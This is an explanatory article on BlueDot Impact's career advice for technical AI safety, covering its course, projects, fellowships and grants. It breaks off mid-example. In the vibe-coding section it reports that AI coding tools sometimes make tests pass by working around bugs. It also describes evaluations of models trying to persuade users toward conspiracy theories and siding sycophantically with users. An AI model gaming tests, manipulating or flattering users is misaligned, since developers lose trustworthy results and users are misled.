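# BlueDot Impact's career guidance for technical AI safety

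## BlueDot Impact and the career unit of its technical course

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, and tries to move people who finish them into full-time work in those fields. Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to limit the harm they can do. BlueDot teaches it in a 30-hour course called Technical AI Safety, and the last of the course's six units covers careers. Most of BlueDot's advice to technical people on what to do next starts in that unit. BlueDot advises them to make a plan, finish a small public project, apply for jobs and fellowships, and look for funding if they need it to move into the field full-time.

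The organisation began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. In 2022 the team behind AGI Safety Fundamentals, an early course on the risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), set up a separate body. BlueDot Impact said at the launch that this would let it concentrate on courses alone. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and a total above 10,000 by November 2026. More than half of its alumni have therefore taken part since the start of 2025. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, employs 20 people, and plans to employ 50 within a year.

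BlueDot has raised $71 million and given out $12.6 million in grants. Its largest donor on record is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much of the AI safety field. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support* (2024) was a two-year grant of about $5 million, and Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a later one of $25.6 million over three years. The two grants make up a little over 40 percent of the total. Older descriptions of BlueDot that are still online give much smaller numbers. In a post from when it had five staff, BlueDot put the money raised at $34 million. It was in a hurry, the same post explains, because it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and thought the world needed 100,000 by 2030.

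It is less clear how many alumni end up in such work. BlueDot Impact's home page says that 25 percent of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the phrase next to the figure. In a 2025 post, BlueDot Impact counted around 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs out of roughly 5,000 people trained. But on its current course page, it counts only "100s" of the 10,000 as now working on making AI go well. Different definitions may explain the gap, since a high-impact job need not be in AI and not everyone who starts a course graduates, but the 25 percent can't be taken as the chance of getting a technical safety job.

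### The Technical AI Safety course

Participants cover the same content in either six days, at five hours a day, or six weeks, at five hours a week. For each unit they spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call led by an AI safety expert. BlueDot runs many groups across time zones and matches people by availability, so the course has no fixed timetable.

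BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course describes three kinds of participant. Researchers have a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a related field, and understand how models work, but don't yet know which safety problems suit them. Engineers have shipped products and built large systems, and may find the field academic and hard to enter from industry. Early-career participants are students at top universities or recent graduates who have already read seriously about AI and are weighing fellowships, graduate school or jobs they haven't yet identified. BlueDot tells people who fit none of these groups to apply anyway.

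The entry requirements are light for a technical course. Applicants should know roughly how developers train and fine-tune large language models, that progress in AI comes from data, algorithms and computing power, and that neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score. BlueDot considers its two-hour AI Foundations course enough preparation. It strongly recommends, but does not require, its AGI Strategy course, which covers where AI is heading and what might make it go well.

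Five units come before the career unit. Unit 1 covers the technical challenge, and Unit 2 covers methods for training safer models, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. Unit 3 is about detecting danger, mainly through evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. Participants look at how one of four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta) runs its evaluations. Unit 4 covers interpretability, the attempt to work out what is going on inside a model. Unit 5 covers defences, on the assumption that some harm will get through.

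### Unit 6: choosing a focus

The last unit, "Start contributing", opens with a step called "Choose your focus", which has four assigned readings that take about 35 minutes in all. BlueDot Impact's May 2026 syllabus, *Making AI go well*, lists the whole step at an hour and 50 minutes, which leaves about 75 minutes for exercises. The exercises require a free account.

The first item on BlueDot Impact's *Choose your focus* is *Mini Blog Post 3*, a short personal essay by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and appears among BlueDot's alumni. The essay, which is not about AI, splits reaching a goal into working out what needs doing and then doing it, and argues that the second is easy to neglect. Nanda describes his own tendency to put things off and thinks the problem is very common. His remedy is to make action a habit and a part of one's identity. When faced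 with a small choice, he suggests asking which option brings you closer to the person you want to be, rather than agonising over which is correct. He grants that working out the right thing to do is "also a vital skill", but puts it second to acting. His only evidence is his own experience and some observation of friends. The choice to open with this essay suggests that BlueDot thinks its graduates are more likely to stall than to rush into the wrong thing.

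Two of BlueDot's own essays follow. In *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, BlueDot says that anyone who can code probably should, except people who already have a strong portfolio and those whose experience would count for more elsewhere. The second essay is a guide for software engineers to making a first contribution in under a week. One project it suggests is to replicate a published experiment to see whether its result holds, with one small change of the participant's own.

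*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by Kidd, is the last assigned reading and is about employers. In early 2024, staff at MATS, a large, competitive fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, organisation leaders and funders, about the kinds of people the field lacked. The report presents their views collectively, without attributing any to individuals. It sorts researchers into three types. Connectors turn loose theoretical ideas into new lines of research, iterators are strong experimenters who advance existing lines, and amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing and communicating.

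Demand varied with the size of the employer. The safety teams of the largest AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff both wanted Iterators first. The large companies' teams ideally wanted experienced ones who could clear a backlog of experiments. At organisations of ten to thirty people, MATS ranked Amplifiers higher. For participants choosing a focus, this means that most openings are for people who run experiments well, and fewer are for original theorists. The interviews are getting old, though. MATS carried out 23 new ones in the last quarter of 2025 and described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

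### Making a plan, and the lists that follow

The second step was called "Make a plan" in January 2026 and "Create your 1-pager" in May, when BlueDot allowed an hour for it. The assigned material in "Make a plan" is a template for a personal action plan and one essay, Marius Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* (2022).

Hobbhahn wrote it after about a year of independent research alongside a doctorate, and starts by asking who should work independently. Existing institutions would like to hire anyone who can set a good research agenda and carry it out alone, and anyone not yet good enough to be hired will probably do poor research alone. Hobbhahn's answer includes doctoral students with a side project, researchers whose agenda no institution has taken up, and people who can't or don't want to work full-time. But many who ask about independent research want to build skills instead.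 Hobbhahn wants them to decide between research and skill-building before they start, because only research aims at a new result.

The essay then recommends writing two or three pages before starting a project, setting out its goal, how it would do any good, the concrete steps, and how it relates to existing work. It suggests sending them to someone more senior, who can judge whether the project is worthwhile and feasible for one person. It also advises researchers to commit from the outset to publishing something, even if it only reports that nothing worked. Finally, it advises them to keep asking how likely further work is to change their final decision about the project, and to drop it if the answer is "not very".

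Hobbhahn justifies this structure by describing how independent projects usually go. A researcher wins a grant for a plausible proposal, hits obstacles, narrows the question twice, runs out of time and publishes something unfinished. He also thinks that joining an organised programme is almost surely better than working alone if the researcher's interests overlap with the programme's, and worries that solo research will become the default whenever institutions are short of places. BlueDot therefore pairs its encouragement to act with a reading that is fairly cautious about acting alone.

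Lists of places to apply follow the plan, one for jobs and three for fellowships (technical, policy and other). A research fellowship is a fixed-term, usually funded placement in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. At Pivotal, for example, fellows spend nine weeks in London on a project and meet their mentor every week. The technical list in BlueDot Impact's *Next steps* has only the Anthropic Fellows Programme and BlueDot's own follow-on program, Project Sprint, in which participants spend about 25 hours on one technical project with weekly expert check-ins. The policy list, also in *Next steps*, has BlueDot's governance course, two research institutes' fellowships and a further set of American fellowships. Participants who want to compare technical fellowships will find more on the course's public page, which names eight.

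### The older "Alignment careers guide"

BlueDot used to give its technical graduates a much longer document, Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). It was a guide for people considering direct work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. BlueDot republished it on its course website as the "Alignment careers guide", and the audio version is credited to Rogers-Smith, "with minor updates by Adam Jones". Jones was BlueDot's technical specialist and later went to work on safety at Anthropic.

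Rogers-Smith took the guide's six types of role from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher. Much of the sorting depends on "research taste", which Rogers-Smith defines as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing.

| Role | Work | Main skills | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead, theoretical | Proposes and leads projects that consist mostly of thinking and writing | Exceptional reasoning and research taste, strong knowledge of alignment | Helpful |
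| Research contributor, theoretical | Rare: in May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of openings at one organisation | None listed | None listed |
| Research lead, empirical | Proposes and leads experiments on current systems | Strong research taste, strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning, moderate programming | Most have one |
| Research contributor, empirical | Carries out projects that others propose | Strong programming, moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment | Unnecessary |
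| Professor | Leads an agenda, mentors students, teaches | Strong research taste and knowledge of AI, moderate technical communication | Necessary |
| Software engineer | Builds the tools and codebases that make experiments faster | Strong software engineering, preferably already in hand | None listed |

Rogers-Smith thinks the first big decision is between empirical and theoretical work. Researchers disagreed widely about which was more valuable, so personal fit should decide. The empirical path begins with Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability, followed by a course in deep learning. Next the learner replicates a few foundational papers in a subfield, which could take a couple of hundred hours, and publishes the code. Replication suits beginners because they know in advance that the method works and what good performance looks like. People who want to lead research also need research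 experience under a good supervisor, and should form their own views on alignment because they will be choosing what to work on.

Rogers-Smith also gave readers some external benchmarks. DeepMind was probably interested in interviewing engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Andy Jones of Anthropic proposed a harder test, which was whether someone could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work. Rogers-Smith added that this was the bar for someone who would be useful in their first week, not for someone who might become useful later. For theory, the suggested trial was about 50 hours of reading on one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it. Rogers-Smith apologised for knowing little about theoretical careers.

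The guide records disagreement about doctorates, both over how well a PhD teaches research taste and over whether there is time for one. A student can graduate and still contribute if artificial general intelligence is fifteen years off, but probably not if it is five. This sort of advice can age badly, since five years from the guide's publication is 2027. The practical details can too, as the bootcamps it recommends had application deadlines in 2022.

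The guide is now the first item in the optional reading for "Make a plan", next to 80,000 Hours' review of the same career. The assigned readings keep parts of its advice, especially on replication and making finished work public. Rogers-Smith had learners build foundations and then test themselves on substantial replications, whereas BlueDot now wants anyone who can already code to try a project of 20 to 40 hours first and learn what it requires along the way. People who dislike the work can find that out in less time this way. But BlueDot's approach suits fewer readers, since Rogers-Smith was writing partly for undergraduates who hadn't yet learned Python, and BlueDot still tells people who can't code to learn that first. Neither order is based on a comparison of how people fared. Rogers-Smith drew on the opinions of a dozen or so researchers, and BlueDot draws on conversations with hiring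 managers.

BlueDot's emphasis was still changing in late 2026. On 11 November, Li-Lian Ang published "Don't just get a job, solve the problem" on BlueDot Impact's blog. *About this blog* now recommends the post to newcomers, advising them to start with a problem they want to solve rather than with open jobs. This advice fits the unit's first step, choosing a focus, better than it fits the lists of openings at the end.

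## Independent projects: when to do one and how

BlueDot Impact uses "project" to mean a small piece of research or engineering that one person can finish and publish within a few weeks. It recommends one to people who can code and keep applying for research or engineering roles without getting the ones they want. It also recommends one to people who aren't sure technical work suits them, because they will learn more from trying the work than from reading about it or asking others. Its third group is people early in building their skills, who will have something for a portfolio even if the project doesn't lead to a job.

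BlueDot sets a low bar for "can code" that doesn't require professional experience. A person should feel comfortable completing a simple coding project alone, which means reading and reviewing code, writing basic functions and loops, and working out what to do when something breaks.

BlueDot advises people with a strong portfolio to apply for jobs before doing a project. Hiring managers and researchers told BlueDot that applicants often underestimate their own experience or overestimate what a role needs, and that reapplying doesn't count against them. BlueDot also doubts that a project is right for people who think code is the only way to contribute, especially those several years into a career, who may have expertise that others would need months to acquire. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a BlueDot event announcement, says that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants,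 while vacancies for programme managers, chiefs of staff and similar roles often attract only a few. An experienced operations manager who spends a week learning to replicate a paper may therefore be preparing for jobs that are harder to get.

### A first contribution in a week

BlueDot Impact wrote its one-week guide for experienced software engineers who don't know where in AI safety their skills fit. It advises them to start by blocking out 20 to 40 hours in their calendar, in sessions of two to four hours, and finding someone to work with or report to. They should aim to finish something by the end of the week, and can schedule more time afterwards if they want to continue.

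Fixing open issues in a safety tool is the option closest to ordinary engineering. BlueDot suggests choosing two to five issues suitable for newcomers, or asking the tool's maintainers what needs improving. Anthony Duong, for example, spent a few weekends submitting changes to TransformerLens, a software library for studying the insides of language models.

Replication with a small change is closer to research. The engineer should replicate one interesting finding rather than a whole paper. Anyone who wants to stay near 20 hours should pick a paper with public code and data, because working out how to implement a method takes much longer. Evaluations are among the easier things to rebuild from scratch, since they don't require deep knowledge of machine learning. BlueDot tells newcomers not to worry much about novelty, because good research taste takes months to develop.

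An engineer can also make someone else's research easier to reproduce by trying to run a paper's public code and fixing whatever breaks. They might add a missing dependency, clarify the instructions or write a script that saves the next person repetitive work. By the end, they should have reported the problem or submitted a fix to the project.

For experimental projects, BlueDot advises getting a quick first result before running a large number of tests. Sometimes typing a prompt into a model and reading the output is enough. If nothing interesting happens, the engineer has lost an hour and can change the idea.

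BlueDot recommends spending at least one full day on the write-up, or about 40 percent of a 20-hour project. It advises this even for engineers who think they can write faster, because work nobody reads won't improve AI safety and because people will judge the author's understanding of the subject by the write-up. The post should open with what the author did and then explain why it matters. BlueDot also advises dividing writing time among formats according to how long people will spend reading each one, so a thread on X that many people see deserves as much effort as a detailed post. It recommends publishing research on X and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites that many safety researchers use. BlueDot thinks newcomers are far more likely to be ignored than to receive the public criticism they may fear.

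### The Project Sprint

People who want more support can apply for the free 25-hour sprint. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, participants have a weekly one-hour check-in call with about eight peers and an expert, and also report regularly on their progress. The January 2026 round lasted five weeks, or about five hours a week. Graduates of the Technical AI Safety course get priority, but others can get in by showing equivalent knowledge.

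Applicants need professional coding experience or a few completed projects, which is a slightly higher requirement than in the essay. Mentors help participants choose and narrow an idea but don't teach them to code. People who aren't comfortable coding can do a written project instead, such as a post reflecting on an earlier BlueDot course. Participants can apply for a Rapid Grant to cover computing costs.

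BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, the outline of the sprint's materials, has units on picking a project, testing ideas, iterating, writing up and giving a demonstration. Every participant is supposed to publish a blog post and a thread on X, and BlueDot features the best projects on its site. Some projects also appear at BlueDot's online *Technical AI Safety Demo Day*, where participants give talks of two or three minutes and then take questions in small groups.

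In the January 2026 round, Begmuratov asked whether language models will try to talk users into conspiracy theories. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had already built an evaluation that counts a model's attempts to persuade, whether or not they would work on a real person. Begmuratov ran it on four models with publicly available weights, using 100 statements that promoted conspiracy theories. The models tried to persuade in 85 to 100 percent of cases, in line with FAR.AI's original result. An AI model did all the grading, so any bias in that model could have affected every figure.

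Begmuratov also reported that safety training gets weaker in small models in languages such as Uzbek, but the evidence is thin. In informal trials before the main run, two small models gave incoherent answers in Uzbek, which may only mean that they are bad at Uzbek.

FAR.AI was still working on the question. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. Begmuratov's replication borrowed its method but covered different models and milder topics, so it still contributed to an open question.

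Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. It builds on a benchmark from Cheng and colleagues' *ELEPHANT* (2025), which presents models with real moral disputes from a Reddit forum, each told from both sides in turn. Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with whoever was telling the story in 48 percent of cases. Wang extended the test to DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and measured a rate of 49 percent, compared with 66 percent for DeepSeek V3.

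Wang then checked the test data, in which an automated process had rewritten each post from the other person's point of view, and found that 52 percent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. When Wang kept only the faithful ones, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points. This is probably the more useful finding, because it affects any model tested on the same data. The other finding, that reasoning reduces sycophancy, has weaker support because it rests on a comparison of two models.

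### A 25-hour budget

In a hypothetical project, a web developer wants to replicate a paper's evaluation, which found that a model abandons a correct answer 40 percent of the time when the user insists that it is wrong. As an extension, the developer will test whether the model abandons correct answers more often when the user claims to be an expert.

| Hour | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Skim four papers and check that their code and data are available | One paper and a backup |
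| 3 | Read the chosen paper closely | One figure to reproduce |
| 4 | Try ten questions by hand, pushing back on correct answers | A first sign of whether the effect exists |
| 5–7 | Install the code, repair it, run 20 questions | A working test |
| 8 | Read all 20 conversations and grade them by hand | A check on the automatic grader |
| 9–10 | Run the full set of 300 questions | The replicated figure |
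| 11–12 | Investigate any gap from the published figure | An explanation, or a mismatch to report |
| 13–15 | Repeat the 300 questions with a user who claims expertise | The new result |
| 16 | Grade 50 randomly chosen conversations by hand | An error rate for the grader |
| 17 | Calculate margins of error and draw one chart | The main figure for the post |
| 18–21 | Draft the post | A full draft |
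| 22 | Ask a colleague to read it and explain it back | A list of unclear passages |
| 23 | Revise | The final post |
| 24 | Write the thread | A short version |
| 25 | Tidy the code and publish everything | A public project |

The number of questions determines how much the developer can conclude. For a rate *p* measured on *n* questions, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is roughly 2√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). At a rate of 40 percent, that is about 22 percentage points with 20 questions and about 6 with 300. The 20-question run can therefore show that the code works, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the published figure holds. Even with 300 questions in each version, a rise of three or four points when the user claims expertise would be little evidence of a real effect.

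This plan allows only three hours for finding and reading a paper. One reader of the one-week guide objected in the comments that this step could use up much of the time for someone who chooses to repair a paper's code. The paper must be possible to reproduce, but not so easily that nothing needs fixing, and checking this means reading each candidate. The reader asked whether BlueDot had a list of suitable papers.

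The objection is a good one. If the invented developer discovered in hour 7 that the code was unusable, they would lose 7 of the 17 hours before writing, and probably the extension too. Begmuratov had a similar problem. The original plan was to replicate a 2025 study of poems used to attack models, but the paper didn't give enough detail, and Begmuratov switched to the FAR.AI study after talking to a mentor.

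The readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, on picking a project, include a review of the whole field and a set of 30-hour projects on models with public weights. The optional readings include research agendas and proposals from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. These help with finding ideas, but the code that comes with a promising idea may not work. Lists of ideas also go out of date. An older one that BlueDot wrote for its alignment course proposes several experiments on Llama 2, a model from 2023.

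In that older list, BlueDot encouraged participants to find their own project because the search was good practice. That makes sense for someone learning to choose research questions, but it is less useful to someone who has 25 hours and needs a finished piece of work. For that person, a mentor who can reject a bad paper early may be the best reason to join the sprint instead of working alone.

### How much a project helps with hiring

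BlueDot Impact calls an excellent project one of the strongest hiring signals. It bases this on conversations with hiring managers in government, nonprofits and frontier AI companies, who it says all agreed. In the one-week guide, it adds that several managers had made offers to candidates, or moved them ahead faster, because of excellent projects.

The claim is plausible because a project is a sample of the work, and an applicant without a relevant degree or job has few other ways to provide one. BlueDot also thinks most AI safety organisations care little about credentials, which would make a sample matter more.

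But conversations like these can't show how much difference a project makes. Managers are much more likely to remember a candidate whose project led to an offer than applicants with decent projects who never got an interview. Someone who can produce excellent work in a week is probably a strong candidate anyway, so employers might have hired some of these people without the project. A better test would compare how many interviews and offers similar applicants get with and without projects. BlueDot also runs the sprint, so it isn't a neutral source on whether projects help.

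The published examples also show what the best participants can do in five weeks, rather than what an applicant can expect from an average project. BlueDot Impact posted at least eight projects from the January 2026 round, all labelled "outstanding" or "top" submissions. One participant, Faw Ali, is building a start-up called Ocarina Labs from a tool that generates evaluations.

One 25-hour replication is a start on the track record employers want, but most applicants will probably need more. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers in technical research, policy and communications said they had trouble finding people who could own and lead work independently. The track record they wanted could come from years of professional experience or from "a few impressive projects".

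### Letting AI write the code

Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI model and letting the model write it. In the purest form, according to a 2026 Nature feature, the user looks at the product and never at the code, though many people look at both.

Sam Dower's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, published by BlueDot Impact in March 2026, tells participants to use AI for all their coding. Dower puts the sprint at 30 hours and thinks that is too short to learn both engineering and research. Dower advises participants to work on research taste, which they develop by running many experiments and changing their minds when the results surprise them. Faster coding leaves more time for experiments and writing. Dower also thinks coding with AI is worth practising because models will remain faster than people at writing code.

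Participants still need to know that the code runs the experiment they intended. Dower suggests they ask the same model to summarize the code and question it until they feel confident. This is the weakest part of the advice, because the model's explanation may repeat a mistake it made about the experiment when it wrote the code. Rabin (2026), in slides for a meeting on climate-model software, warned that AI tools sometimes make tests pass by working around a bug, and write tests that don't test what they should. The scientists *Nature* interviewed found the tools impressive and much faster, but urged caution.

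Coding models have improved since then, so such mistakes are probably rarer. They still matter in an evaluation, because a bug there often produces a believable number instead of an error message. Suppose the invented developer's grader counts "I see your point, but my answer is the same" as giving way. The code runs without errors, but the rate comes out too high. Reading the conversations in hour 8 would catch this, whereas asking the model about its code might not. The developer can also check the replication against the published figure, but the extension has no such figure, so hand-checking matters most there.

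BlueDot's sprint still had a coding requirement at the end of November 2026, despite this advice. The requirement is compatible with the advice if it is mainly about judging code. Being able to write basic functions and loops matters less when a model writes them, but reading and reviewing code matters at least as much as before, because participants are responsible for code they didn't write.

Vibe coding also changes what a project can show an employer. Dower argues that nobody will be impressed by code written by hand, and that clear thinking and depth of research will count instead. That seems right for research roles but less convincing for engineering roles, where the managers BlueDot spoke to wanted people who could make good design decisions about complex systems. A short experiment coded by a model is poor evidence of that skill. A fix to a widely used safety tool is somewhat better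 evidence, since a maintainer has to review it before accepting it. BlueDot also claims that projects help people prepare for technical interviews, but a vibe-coded project helps less if the interviewer expects them to code unaided.

If most applicants can now produce a working experiment in an afternoon, having one would distinguish them less, and employers would learn more from how an applicant chose the question and checked the answer. In Wang's project, a model could have written all of the code, but someone still had to suspect that the rewritten posts were faulty and read them.

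## Applying for jobs, fellowships and transition funding

People with a finished project can start applying at once, and BlueDot Impact thinks many of them hold back because they misjudge how much experience they need. Employers don't hold a second application against anyone, but BlueDot Impact advises people who reapply to point out what has changed since their last application, because the progress often shows initiative. Sending the same CV three months later probably does little to improve someone's chances.

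In April 2026 posts about its courses, BlueDot Impact complained that dozens of applicants every round give "apply for fellowships" as their plan. It had rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and accepted people with modest titles who were already building things, writing or applying for roles.

BlueDot's staff look for promising participants during the course and introduce people to hiring managers and fellowship organizers. Staff choose whom to scout, so participants aren't guaranteed an introduction. BlueDot also offers to help people decide which fellowship to apply for. Alumni share job leads and look for collaborators in its Slack community, where everyone can read the channel.

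### Fellowships and ARENA

According to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), mentored programmes are the most common route into a research role for people outside the field. The table compares six of the eight programmes on BlueDot's course page. Anthropic, LASR Labs and Pivotal Research publish most of their own terms and results. Larkin lists the terms for MATS and ARENA, and LASR's latest stipend. The figure for Anthropic's stipend comes from Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, and the description of SPAR comes from *Programs Directory*, an informal guide. Except for Pivotal's, the acceptance rates are rough estimates that Larkin took from a May 2026 post on LessWrong.

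| Programme | Purpose | Length and place | Pay and support | Entry level | Selectivity or outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Research with an established mentor | 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with an optional extension of 6–12 months | $1,250 a week, help with housing, $2,000 a week for computing | Depends on the mentor's stream | Roughly 3–10% get in |
| Anthropic Fellows | Experiments on Anthropic's research priorities | 4 months | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing | No PhD, machine learning experience or publications needed | About 1.6% get in; over 35% later joined Anthropic |
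| LASR Labs | A research paper by a team of three or four | 13 weeks in London | £15,000, food, office space, travel | No fixed experience requirement | 90% of alumni went into AI safety or security |
| Pivotal | A research or policy project with a mentor | 9 weeks in London | Up to 6 months of further funding for strong projects | Past fellows include first-year undergraduates and professionals without degrees | About 3% get in |
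| SPAR | A first supervised research project | Part-time and remote, about 5–40 hours a week | A research mentor | Beginners who can code a bit | Roughly 20% get in |
| ARENA | Engineering training | 4–5 weeks in London | Travel, visas, housing, meals | Python, basic linear algebra, calculus and probability | Prepares people for the research programmes |

SPAR lets someone try research without leaving a job. ARENA teaches the skills the research programmes expect, and anyone who doesn't get a place can work through its public curriculum on their own. Requirements can also vary a lot within one programme. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact mentors a MATS stream for people who want to found a company or a field-building project. For that kind of work, MATS will accept experience from outside AI safety, such as five years of unusually fast promotion at a top consultancy.

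Because acceptance rates are low, it makes sense to apply to several programmes. If each accepted 3 percent of applicants and the results were independent, five applications would give a 14 percent chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.97⁵). At 10 percent, the chance would be 41 percent. But the results aren't independent, because applicants send every programme the same CV and project. A typical applicant's chance is therefore lower than these figures, and a strong applicant's is much higher.

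Pivotal Research argues that low acceptance rates shouldn't deter people whose background and interests plausibly fit. It has shortened its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they choose. Someone who names two mentors might spend two hours on it. At a 3 percent acceptance rate, applicants would together spend about 65 hours on forms for every place awarded, not counting the video interview, work task and personal interview for shortlisted candidates. Pivotal thinks a strong match with one mentor can matter more than overall background, so applicants can improve their odds by reading the mentor list closely.

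The outcome figures look good, but they cover only people who got in. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) describes months of applying for short-term research posts in AI safety, mostly without success. Surveys can also miss people who did get in. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78 percent of the 72 alumni who answered were working on alignment, but only 46 percent of alumni from the first four cohorts answered. The share among all alumni of those cohorts could have been from 36 to 90 percent, depending on what the others were doing.

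The results of Anthropic's fellowship have declined as the programme has grown. Granted AI reports that over 80 percent of the first cohort produced publishable papers and more than 40 percent joined Anthropic. Anthropic now says that, of more than 200 fellows, over 65 percent have published and over 35 percent have joined the company. Recent fellows have had less time to do either, which may account for some of the drop.

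Fellowships may improve fellows' CVs as much as their skills. In the survey behind *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 32 respondents said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, and 30 said it had strengthened their CV. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, found that over 10 percent of fellows had gone on to do another fellowship. It also found, as a preliminary result, that around 80 percent were still working in AI safety.

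### Rapid Grants

BlueDot's small grants originally covered little more than project costs. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offered $50 to $100 for a first experiment, then up to $500 if the early results were promising. BlueDot reimbursed participants after they spent the money, and wouldn't pay for their time, a laptop or an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. Under its general rules for courses, BlueDot expected most grants to be between £50 and £1,000, and typically wouldn't pay people for their time.

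In April 2026, BlueDot Impact announced that it had made 77 grants worth just over $50,000, an average of about $650. It raised the grant limit to $10,000 and widened the scope to events and community building. It had already made a few larger grants of this kind, including $4,800 to AI Safety Poland to run meetups across the country and $8,000 to Zac Saber to leave a start-up programme and test an idea for an AI safety company.

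The April announcement set a goal of tripling the $50,000. By November the total was $4.3 million across 1,359 grants, or about $3,200 each. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* now go up to $20,000 and can cover a recipient's time and living costs. In May, according to a copy of its page in Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, BlueDot still wrote that living expenses "aren't our usual scope", though applicants could make a case for them. People who can't afford to work unpaid, whom the earlier rules didn't help, can now ask for a few paid weeks to explore the field.

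BlueDot Impact's *Grants* are open to people who have never taken one of its courses, but members of its community have a better chance of getting a Rapid Grant. The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in about five days. It pays a lump sum, and the recipient sends a short report within 60 days of finishing. It is hard to judge what the money has achieved, because BlueDot's evidence in April was a handful of grants it had picked as examples, and most of the spending came later.

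### Career Transition Grants

BlueDot Impact's larger *Career Transition Grants* pay people to leave their jobs and move into AI safety or biosecurity. The grants range from $20,000 to $200,000, and BlueDot has awarded 84 of them, totaling $5.3 million. The average is about $63,000, close to what an Anthropic fellow receives in four months. Applicants spend around 45 minutes on the form and wait about two weeks for a decision. BlueDot interviews some applicants before deciding.

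Applicants must show recent evidence that they have started their transition, such as research, policy work or strong achievements in another field. They must also provide milestones and a budget, and explain how their work could help reduce catastrophic risks. They should explain what the money would change, but they don't have to prove that they couldn't make the transition without it. In an earlier version of the grant, BlueDot Impact emphasised learning, exploring opportunities and building a network. It now wants recipients to produce something valuable even if their original plan fails.

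Recipients can't keep another job, even a part-time one. They send a brief weekly update on what they have produced and how their thinking has changed, and have regular calls with a BlueDot adviser. Anyone who finds a full-time role must tell BlueDot and return the unspent money. They don't owe back what they have already spent, so it is safe to keep applying for jobs during the grant.

BlueDot generally won't fund a Master's or doctorate, because it doesn't think a degree is the most direct route for most people. Other funders do support degrees. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded a Master's for Alexandra Souly, a Microsoft software engineer who decided to change careers after taking BlueDot's AGI Strategy course.

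BlueDot can't send grant money to 23 countries and territories. These include Russia, Iran, India and China, the last two of which together have about a third of the world's people. The rule depends on where the money goes, so an Indian engineer living in London may still be eligible and should ask before applying.

Moving into AI safety can be hard even with funding. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience described entering the field as their most complicated career change. A grant can cover living costs during the move, but the recipient still has to find work before the money runs out.

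### The Deep Field Fellowship and Incubator Week

BlueDot also runs full-time programmes in San Francisco. The Deep Field Fellowship is an eight-week introduction to AI safety for people who have already decided to work in the field. It suits newcomers and people who know one part of the field but want to understand the rest. The next round runs from 1 February to 26 March 2027, and BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists flights, housing and food as covered. BlueDot tried a shorter format in 2026 with *Context Week*, where 24 people spent four days in Berkeley reading, debating and drafting memos about their career options.

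Incubator Week is for people who might start an organisation. Participants usually come in pairs, often with a friend or colleague, and spend five days working on a real problem to find out whether they would make good co-founders. They don't need an idea beforehand, but they should know the field and be ready to leave their current work if the week goes well. They study possible threats and test solutions with experts. At the end they can pitch to BlueDot, which may give them up to $200,000 within two weeks.

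BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* has had 50 participants, who have raised more than $10 million from other funders. That is a lot for 50 people, though one or two organisations could account for most of it. BlueDot hasn't yet announced the next round. Incubator Week is probably the wrong place to start for someone with one finished project and no co-founder.

### An engineer with three options

Imagine a software engineer in Toronto in early December 2026. They have six years of professional experience and have just published a 25-hour replication. They spend $4,000 a month and have three months of savings.

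The engineer could apply for jobs now and keep their salary while they wait. Ten applications might take ten evenings. BlueDot tells people with a strong portfolio or strong technical skills to apply first, and the engineer has the skills, though their portfolio is thin, with only one project.

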